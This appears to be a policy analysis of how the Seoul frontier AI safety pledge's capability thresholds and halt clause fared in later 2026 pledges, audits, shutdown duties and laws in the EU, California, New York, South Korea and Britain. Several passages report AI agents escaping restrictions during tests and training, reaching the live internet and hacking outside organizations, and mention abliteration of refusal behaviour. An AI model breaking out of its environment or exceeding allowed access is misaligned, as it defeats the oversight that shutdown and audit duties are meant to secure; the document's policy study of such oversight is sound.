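But an auditor needs a standard to audit against. An auditor of Northfield, the invented company whose model could help people make biological weapons, could confirm that the company ran its tests on time, that its filter worked as designed, and that its safety staff had the power to intervene. The auditor would have no basis for deciding whether a safeguard that fails after 200 hours of attack is good enough, because none of the four steps sets a limit on risk. If the auditor applied Northfield's own framework instead, Northfield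 could pass by loosening its threshold before the audit.

Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, so this arrangement has some value. But financial auditors apply common accounting standards, and regulators can punish them for bad work. AI auditors have no comparable standard for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Their reports will go to the company's directors, and the four steps don't include publishing them. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Report were useful largely because anyone could read where METR disagreed.

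Trump called the accord "morally binding" and promised to name someone to oversee it. Within days he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President Vance and Bessent among its other members. The task force has since agreed deadlines with the companies, which must set up their safety teams and evaluation partnerships by 31 December 2026 and their controls and review committees by 31 January 2027. The Seoul commitments had only one deadline, for publishing a framework, and most signatories met it or came close, so deadlines may help here too. However, LaCasse points out that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one.

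Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism either. Trump said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which usually acts against companies that deceive consumers and might be expected to act on a broken public promise.

Reactions to the accord depended mostly on what people thought should come next. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation but thought it left other questions unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. His colleague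 Robin Jia was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

Some signatories also described the accord as incomplete. Mark Zuckerberg called it "a start", and Dario Amodei said the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". According to the text, it may make sense to turn the four steps into law "over time". Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to, which probably made the accord easier to sign.

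### American access to models before release

The US government has another voluntary arrangement with developers besides the accord. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a classified process for designating "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to these models before release, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

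The government, not the company, decides whether a model is advanced enough to be covered, and that decision works a little like a threshold. But the process is secret, so the public cannot learn where the threshold is. Crossing it leads only to access. The order rules out any requirement for a license or prior approval, and it gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying covered models.

The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has separate agreements to evaluate models before release with four of the six companies in the Joint Commitment (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI) and with Microsoft. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether this testing would connect to the access scheme. If it did, government testers could check a company's claim about residual risk before the public got the model, but the company could still release it whatever they found.

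### Shutdown duties in the Paris Call

President Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The statement from his February 2025 AI summit had said almost nothing about the Seoul commitments, but the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) credits them and several other initiatives with laying the groundwork for cooperation.

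Its most distinctive promise is that developers will build in ways to switch off any model operations "within their control". These mechanisms can include restrictions and pauses as well as full shutdowns. They must work during training and while only the developer's own staff use the model, a stage that the Seoul text does not clearly cover.

The Paris Call does not specify when a company must use its means of stopping quickly. The Seoul halt clause requires a company to stop under certain conditions but does not require it to build the means of doing so quickly.

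When one of OpenAI's agents reached the live internet in September, the company had to stop the training run, and no capability threshold would have triggered that decision. For an accident of that kind, a tested way to shut a model down is more useful than a carefully worded threshold.

The words "within their control" exclude models that other people have downloaded. Mistral, for example, publishes the weights of many of its models and cannot switch off copies on its users' computers. The signatories acknowledge a related danger, abliteration, in which someone edits a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse requests. They say it is important to address this while preserving the benefits of open models, but promise no particular measure. A threshold would matter most for open models, because the developer cannot take back published weights and so has to decide before release whether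 the risk is tolerable.

### Evaluation in the Paris Call, and its critics

The passages on outside evaluation are inconsistent. In one, all the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognized, with independent third-party evaluation. In another, developers agree to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company can cite the last phrase to keep its current arrangements.

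The promise of strict compliance also depends on a country having standards to comply with. Four of the nine companies (Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI) are based in the United States, which did not sign. On the day of the Joint Commitment, Trump promised that his government would not support calls for "guardrails" or other restrictions. Foreign authorities could still set standards for models sold in their countries.

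Policymakers, researchers and developers also promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would include shared technical standards and methods, and focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This pledge is the closest successor to the threshold work that ministers promised in Seoul, but it has no deadline and does not mention limits.

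Companies that use the same tests can set different limits. For example, two companies might report that their models completed the same simulated attack in six of ten attempts. A shared testing method would let readers compare the results with confidence, which is often impossible now. But the companies could still disagree about whether six successes were too many, and one could release its model while the other held back.

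CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call is too weak, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared risk limits. Macron said that everyone had made commitments on three priorities: independent and public evaluation, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. LawZero, the safety organization that Yoshua Bengio founded, was among the research groups that supported the text.

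CeSIA is right about enforcement, since the text contains no penalty and nobody is responsible for deciding whether a company has complied. But the Paris Call could make breaches easier to discover. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, including employees of AI companies, and the signatories agreed to share information about serious incidents. Under the Seoul commitments, the public may never learn that a company misjudged a model's residual risk unless the company admits it. An employee who disagreed with that judgment could now report the evidence confidentially, at least in the nine countries that signed.

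### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organization that hosts discussions on international affairs, then ran confidential talks to draft principles, which it published on 4 December. AI companies helped write the principles and face no consequences for ignoring them, so newspapers were generous in comparing the principles to Magna Carta, the 1215 charter that limited the power of English kings.

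It is unclear whether any company signed the Dumfries House Principles on AI. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers to "participants" from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and others, and the Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes the principles as guidelines developed with the companies. But LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls several of the companies signatories. The difference matters because a company that helped draft the principles and welcomed them has promised less than one that signed.

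Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings. The two most relevant to severe risk are "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate". The others cover topics such as education, fulfilling work and the environment. Each principle comes with practical implications, some fairly specific. For example, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about health or justice.

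A company could cite prudence as a reason either to halt a dangerous model or to release it with extra monitoring. The Ditchley Foundation says it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, so it would be unfair to judge the principles as a failed attempt at one. Their main use will probably be rhetorical. If a company that praised them later removes every way to appeal to a human, campaigners can quote that praise.

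Stuart Russell welcomed the principles but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks, and warnings that AI could soon undermine encryption, showed that companies could not keep acting as though they alone decide what happens. He also criticized governments for trying to attract AI companies with incentives while the companies themselves warned about their products.

### Whether audits and shutdown duties replace the threshold clause

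No government has withdrawn the Seoul commitments, and the Paris Call cites them with approval, so on paper the threshold clause remains in force for all 20 signatories. Arguably, the later pledges did not need to repeat the clause because it still applies.

That argument would be stronger if companies still kept the clause in full. Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February 2026. If the White House had put the halt clause in the Joint Commitment, which came seven months later, Anthropic would have had to restore the promise or refuse to sign. Audits were easier to agree on because a company can accept an auditor without accepting any particular limit.

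The new promises also reflect failures in 2026, when AI agents escaped their restrictions during tests and training. Auditing the controls and building a reliable way to shut models down are sensible responses.

Audits and shutdown duties, which have replaced the threshold clause in new company pledges, do much less about misuse. A model that helps a novice make a biological weapon may be working exactly as designed and following its user's instructions. It could pass an audit of the company's controls, and it would shut down at once if anyone asked. The danger comes from offering the model to the public at all, so someone has to decide beforehand how much of that danger is acceptable. Audits and shutdown duties don't require that decision, as the threshold clause did.

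The promises would work better together. An auditor under the Joint Commitment could check whether a model's residual risk was below the threshold in the company's safety framework, and the company could use the shutdown mechanism from the Paris Call if the risk was not. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed all the pledges needed for this, but none of the texts connects them. The American task force's deadlines require only that auditors and committees exist.

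### A call to convene states when thresholds are crossed

Thresholds have remained more common in statements by governments. On 21 September 2026, the Norwegian and Finnish leaders launched an appeal for tighter control of frontier AI. They asked companies for mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, and asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

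*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc counted 21 countries the next day (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The statement remains open to others.

Under this proposal, crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting rather than a halt, but a meeting could still be useful. Almost four weeks passed between OpenAI's warning that Astra might be Critical and the model's release. In that time, governments could have compared intelligence about likely attackers, warned hospitals and power companies, and asked OpenAI to explain its safeguards and perhaps delay the release.

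Such a body could not rely on companies' own thresholds. Astra would have triggered a meeting because OpenAI had a threshold for cyberattacks. Claude Mythos Preview would not have, because Anthropic had no such threshold, even though it considered the model too dangerous for general release. The body would therefore need common thresholds, which governments promised in Seoul but never delivered. The Call for Control does not specify who would write them. Stanciuc calls them "agreed-upon", but that word is not in the statement.

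The bigger weakness is that only two of the Seoul signatories' six home governments, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, have signed. They are home to three of the 20 companies, whereas the home governments of 17 backed the Seoul ministers' promise. Without the United States, the institution could convene states to discuss an American model but would have little power to inspect it.

France and Britain were also missing in September. Both later signed the Paris Call, which cites the Call for Control but doesn't adopt its idea that governments meet when AI reaches a capability threshold. Instead, the signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing information about incidents. That mechanism would probably be used after an incident, while a capability threshold could bring governments together before one.

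Many governments also have other priorities. Organizers of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity to use and govern AI first, while most other groups put safety first. China is building its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish it. A body that brings states together to discuss dangerous models would need to include both China and the United States, and neither has endorsed the idea.

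### The Manchester Compact and the Geneva summit

Britain hopes to reach both countries through the G20, a group of major economies that it will chair in 2027. The G20's members include the home governments of 18 of the 20 Seoul signatories, all except the two Emirati ones. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

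- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham described the underlying principle, that humans must always keep control of AI systems, as a line in the sand. It sounds like a red line, since it has no exception for models with good safeguards. But under the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, and Burnham's principle would fail that test. If a company lost control of one agent for an hour, as OpenAI arguably did in September, people could reasonably disagree about whether it had crossed Burnham's line.

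Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The institute has tested many frontier models, so it is well placed to suggest measurable limits, although the announcement does not commit it to any.

Persuading the United States will be difficult. In late September it agreed with China on a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said a few days later that he had not wanted to do anything with China "because we're leading". Time is also short. The G20 leaders will not meet under British chairmanship until November 2027, and Thesis9 reports that Burnham thinks that is too long to wait.

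The Geneva summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 comes about five months earlier. The Swiss government settled on broad outlines for it in August 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). The Swiss priorities do not mention severe risks, though these could fit under reliable and responsible AI. The only company promise due at Geneva is the one from New Delhi to publish usage data. If the AI Security Institute's standards include thresholds, Switzerland could put thresholds on the Geneva agenda, three years after ministers in Seoul promised to work on them.

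## How the pledge passed into law

The newer pledges left out the threshold clause, but by then lawmakers had written other parts of the Seoul text into statute. The Seoul commitments contain five promises that a law can turn into duties: to publish a framework, define thresholds, test models against them, report the results, and not go ahead when the risk is too high. The EU, California and New York have each adopted the first four in some form. The fifth, the halt clause, has a counterpart only in a voluntary EU code.

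| Promise | European Union | California | New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | In full to the regulator, with a public summary where necessary | Yes | Yes | No |
| Define thresholds | The company sets measurable tiers | The company sets its own | The company sets its own | No |
| Test models | Before release, normally with outside evaluators | As the company's framework describes | As the company's framework describes | Assess risks throughout a system's life |
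| Report | Full report by release, serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Summary at release, serious incidents within 15 days | Summary at release, serious incidents within 72 hours | Results go to the science ministry |
| Refrain | Unless the company finds the risk acceptable | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
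| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 22 January 2026 |

### The AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. Under Article 55, they must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article doesn't mention thresholds or set a point at which a company must stop.

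Those details are in the *Code of Practice* (2025), whose Safety and Security chapter Samwald, Ziosi, Zacherl and colleagues drafted. The code is voluntary, and the European Commission says it adds no obligations to those in the Act. Following it gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act, and companies that don't sign must show this another way. Breaching the code is therefore not illegal in itself, but a signatory that ignored it would struggle to show that it had met Article 55.

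Each signatory must write a framework with "systemic risk tiers", which are the code's version of capability thresholds. A tier must be measurable and describe what a model can do, although it may also take account of the model's tendencies or of risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company also describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

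The code requires tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This fills gaps in companies' own policies. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks when the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in 2025. Both companies have signed the code, so they need measurable tiers for these risks. OpenAI may also need a new cyber tier, because Astra has already reached Critical, the highest level in its framework.

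### When a risk is not acceptable

The company must also write and justify acceptance criteria, which are rules for deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable, because the model's tier alone does not determine this. The Seoul text has no clear equivalent.

The company must also leave a safety margin, which should allow for the model improving after testing, the tests missing some of its abilities, or people getting around the safeguards.

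Measure 4.2 is the code's counterpart to the halt clause. A signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must add safeguards, withhold or recall the model if necessary, and then assess the risks again before proceeding.

This is stricter than the halt clause, which does not clearly apply to a company that is unsure about its safeguards. Under the code, such a company has to wait. Measure 4.2 also covers a company's own use of its models, which the Seoul text does not clearly do. But the company still decides whether the risk is acceptable.

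Northfield, the invented company whose safeguards failed after 40 hours of attack, would have less freedom under the code. It would need written criteria for judging whether the repaired safeguards were good enough, with a margin for attackers more skilled than its testers. Normally it would also have to bring in independent evaluators. Northfield could still rewrite the tier so that its model no longer reached it, but it would have to record how and why it changed the tier, send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days, and justify the weaker tier.

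### What the regulator and the public receive

A company should give the AI Office a report by the time its model goes on the market. The report sets out the company's detailed reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It also includes all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report and take up to 15 more business days to send the full one. The office does not have to approve the model first, so the public may get access before the office has finished reading the report.

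The public receives less information under the code than under the Seoul pledge. Signatories of the code publish summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed. Signatories normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

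### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Nine of the 22 also signed the Seoul pledge: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Meta publicly refused to sign the code in July 2025. No Chinese, South Korean or Emirati company is on the list.

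Many of the others are small European developers to which the safety chapter probably does not apply. The chapter's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk. They warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years and urged the Commission to update it. A regulator with hundreds of reports to read would have less time for the few models that could help someone build a weapon.

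### European enforcement at the end of 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests were the first use of the new powers.

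On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that officials had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

In the first test of these powers, the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) says both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The office's questions cover outside evaluation, how the companies monitor use of their models, and security, including whether models can break out of the environments where they run.

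*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. Formal probes could open before the end of the month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

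The companies may have a defense. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it is unclear whether it covers the Hugging Face break-in, according to New York Times reporting that Uuk (2026) summarizes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Lawyers whom Constantin cites go further and say that the exemption puts testing outside the Act. If they are right, the code's promises about development would be hard to enforce, since the Commission can impose fines only for breaches of the Act. A dangerous model could then do serious damage inside a company, or escape from it, before the enforceable duties applied.

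The AI Office is also short of staff. Only 40 of its 140 employees work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news agency Agence Europe. The drafters of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how the company defines thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it tests for them, and how it uses the results to decide whether to deploy a model.

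The law therefore requires companies to have thresholds but lets them choose where to set them. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But this definition only determines which dangers a framework must cover. Like xAI's figure of 100 deaths, it sets no limit on how likely such a disaster may be.

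When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. That is a small amount for the companies involved. The EU's maximum fine for a company with annual sales of $20 billion would be $600 million.

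A company can also weaken its framework, but it must publish and explain any significant change within 30 days, much as the Seoul text requires. On 24 February 2026, almost eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which the law did not require it to keep. The company had also published a separate document for complying with SB 53, so the policy it weakened may not have been the one the law makes binding.

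### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Anterola and colleagues note that the two laws use the same definition of catastrophic harm. Both also require each company to set its own thresholds and follow the framework it publishes. The RAISE Act differs mainly in setting a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeated violations, and in creating an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

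The bill New York's legislature had passed in June 2025 was much stricter. It prohibited companies from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. California's legislature had passed a similar prohibition in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

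These prohibitions would have gone further than the Seoul halt clause, because a court could have decided whether a risk was unreasonable. Legislators in both states voted for them, but the laws the governors eventually signed left them out. Newsom and Hochul were evidently more willing to make companies publish their limits than to let courts judge them.

### Proposals in Washington

A federal law could replace both state laws or go beyond them. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Companies would face fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or up to about $91 million for a violation that lasted a year.

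A permanent board would be well suited to maintain a common hazard scale, if Congress wanted one. California's law now allows one company to label a capability High while another has no label for it. A common scale would let a regulator compare their models, even if each company still decided how much risk to accept.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for a federal law that would override many of them. The order alone cannot repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act. If Congress overrode them without imposing similar duties, American companies' frameworks would become voluntary again, except where foreign law applied. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, so Congress will probably be less willing to pass such a law.

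### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea hosted the summit where companies made the pledge, and its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act seven months later. Under the act, developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They must also monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

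These duties resemble paragraph I of the Seoul text, on assessing risks, but the law has no equivalent of paragraphs II and IV. The operations limit determines which systems the law covers, and companies do not have to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable. Bengio and colleagues describe the law's requirements as disclosure, labelling and evaluation before deployment.

Naver and Samsung, the two South Korean signatories, could therefore comply with the law without keeping the most distinctive parts of their pledge. A company that broke the law would risk little, because the maximum fine is about $20,000 and the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

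### Britain puts principles before a law

Britain and South Korea brokered the Seoul pledge, but Britain still has no comparable law. The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would make developers' voluntary agreements with the government legally binding.

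In September 2026 a parliamentary committee was still calling for a dedicated bill. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since indicated that international principles should come first, Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). His proposed Manchester Compact is meant to provide them.

There is a reasonable case for agreeing on international principles before passing a law. Most frontier developers are American, and a company that disliked a British law could release its models elsewhere first. Common principles would also spare companies from conflicting laws. But the Seoul commitments were already an international agreement, and their supporters expected laws to follow. Two and a half years later, Britain is seeking another set of principles instead of giving legal force to the ones it has. A British law could also directly influence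 one leading developer, Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London.

### How much of this came from Seoul

The pledge came before all of these laws took effect, but that does not show that it caused them. Negotiators had settled the text of the AI Act months before 21 May 2024, when EU governments gave it their final approval and the companies announced their pledge. The UK government text defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and the Act uses the same phrase to define high-impact capabilities. The shared phrase may come from the definition that Britain used before the Bletchley summit.

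The code of practice is much more likely to have drawn on the pledge, because work on it began in July 2024, two months after the Seoul summit. Like the pledge, it combines a framework, thresholds, a rule about when to proceed, and assigned responsibilities. Its drafters also knew the pledge. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had publicly welcomed it, and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote two papers on company thresholds and frameworks.

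However, the final safety chapter does not cite the Seoul commitments. It states only that its list of risks takes "international approaches" into account, as the Act requires. The pledge probably influenced the code, but the official text does not confirm this.

In California, the pledge's influence was probably indirect. The legislature found in SB 53 that major developers had already adopted and published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. The Seoul deadline seems to have prompted several of those frameworks, so it helped create the practice that legislators made compulsory.

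But State Senator Scott Wiener had already proposed compulsory safety plans in SB 1047, which he introduced in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. Without the pledge, California might have passed much the same law, though with fewer existing frameworks to point to.

New York's final text follows California's, so any influence from the Seoul pledge probably came through California's law. The case that the pledge influenced South Korea's law is weaker still. South Korean legislators had been debating AI bills for years before the summit, and a law that applies above a set amount of computation looks more like the EU's approach than the pledge's.

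### Whether an enforceable line is a good one

A critic can object that these laws hold a company to its own threshold without ensuring that the threshold is adequate. They may even encourage vague promises. Suppose one company promises not to release a model if testers can break its safeguards within 500 hours, while another promises only "appropriate" safeguards. If testers break both models' safeguards in 200 hours and both companies release them anyway, a California prosecutor has a clear case against the first company and hardly any case against the second, so a lawyer would advise either company to use the second wording.

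SB 53 and the RAISE Act do little to prevent lax frameworks, and are better at punishing dishonesty than low standards. Journalists and investors can criticize a lax framework because it is public, but they could already do that under the Seoul pledge.

The EU code does more to restrain weak thresholds. A company must show that its tiers and criteria keep the risk acceptable, so it cannot defend itself merely by following a lax tier. Some companies relax their safeguards by comparing themselves with competitors, and the code limits this too. A signatory can do less testing if its model is no riskier than a reference model. But unless the reference model was on the market before the code came out, it must have passed a full assessment, and the signatory needs detailed knowledge of it, so a competitor's reckless release would not normally qualify.

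The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and conclude that the developer accepted too much risk, whereas the Seoul pledge gave no one other than the developer that role.

In practice, the Commission would find it hard to prove that a threshold was too lax. The code does not define how much risk is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues found in late 2025 that there was no clear method for deciding. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, The Future Society, CeSIA and other groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They urge the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about test results and computing power.

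The AI Office would need that capacity to challenge a company that designed and ran the tests and chose the acceptance criteria. Its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic may lead to fines for poor containment, but they have not yet required it to decide whether either company set a threshold too high.

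## Whether company pledges suit capability red lines

Developers in Europe and California now have a legal duty to set thresholds, but no regulator has yet told one that its threshold is too high. Limits on what AI models can do therefore still depend mainly on developers' promises. A capability red line, such as a ban on models that can copy themselves to other computers without permission, would be stricter because it would apply even to models with good safeguards. Whether a company can credibly promise this depends largely on how much it would lose by keeping the promise and whether anyone could detect a violation.

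### What companies can offer that governments cannot

Companies can agree quickly. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow down the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Six companies signed the Joint Commitment at the White House 17 days later. Governments were slower. VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *AI leaders beg* that eleven weeks had passed since the essay without a new law. The Global Call for AI Red Lines had urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, but in early December they were still far from one.

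The companies could sign the Joint Commitment quickly partly because it required little of them. It sets no limit on risk, and some of its steps were already under way. Speed is a good reason to use pledges for testing methods and incident reports, but a weaker one for red lines, because nobody has yet seen companies agree quickly on a point at which they would all have to stop.

Developers also know their models best, since they see a new ability during training, often months before any official does. Voluntary measures let them try different approaches and pursue goals other than avoiding legal trouble, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI developer Thinking Machines, wrote that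 he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate a slowdown before the US government gets involved.

This expertise is a reason to make companies supply the evidence, but not to let them decide how much danger other people are exposed to. An aircraft manufacturer knows far more about its planes than any regulator and runs most of the tests, but it does not set the acceptable crash rate.

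A pledge can also cover companies in countries that a national law cannot reach. The Seoul commitments cover 11 American companies and three Chinese ones, while the two governments have not agreed on a single capability threshold. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks international coordination is probably necessary. If he is right, even the strictest American law would not be enough on its own.

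So far, though, this reach is mostly nominal. None of the Chinese signatories has published a framework, and DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. Lifland prefers a deal between governments, with an early pause in AI research to show China that the United States is serious.

The best argument for pledges is that they can apply during development. The most alarming incidents of 2026 happened during tests and training, but the AI Act may not cover testing before release, and the laws in California and New York never require a company to stop. A company can interrupt a training run within minutes, without waiting for a court to decide whether the run was legal. No law required Anthropic to delay pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model, but VandeHei and Allen report that the company recently delayed it by six weeks.

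Unfortunately, development is also the stage where a broken promise is easiest to hide. If a company trains a model it had promised not to train, perhaps only a few hundred employees will know, whereas everyone can see when it releases a model it had promised to withhold.

Finally, pledges can give lawmakers something to copy. In September, Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, independent testers who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own and has begun working with some. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law to require them. Legislators considering the idea can now ask the evaluators what they were allowed to see.

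However, lawmakers have made only publishing and testing legal duties, while the halt clause appears only in a voluntary code. One reason may be that companies mostly try out practices they find acceptable. Lawmakers can draw on a lot of experience with safety frameworks, but none with abandoning a finished model because of a threshold.

### Why critics want someone else to draw the line

The oldest complaint is that companies write the rules and then judge their own compliance. After the Paris summit in 2025, Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told the columnist Parmy Olson that governments should have turned the voluntary commitments from Bletchley Park and Seoul into requirements. Companies would then have had to run safety tests before deployment and share the results. Olson wanted clearer capability thresholds that would trigger further audits.

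*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* makes the same criticism in more detail. Nothing compels a company to follow its own framework, so it can neglect important provisions or interpret them loosely. The paper calls for one enforceable standard with common thresholds and tests. OpenAI's handling of Astra supports the paper's argument, since the company worked out its standard for Critical models while it was already developing such a model.

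Defenders of self-regulation can point out that outsiders check some of this work and that METR publicly criticized Anthropic's reasoning. Evaluators embedded in a company would see more, but they could not stop a release, and the company that invited them could presumably ask them to leave.

Any limit on AI will need changes, so critics' further objection that companies can change their promises is weaker than it sounds. For example, a permanent ban worded like Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons would have outlawed many existing models that the company did not consider intolerable.

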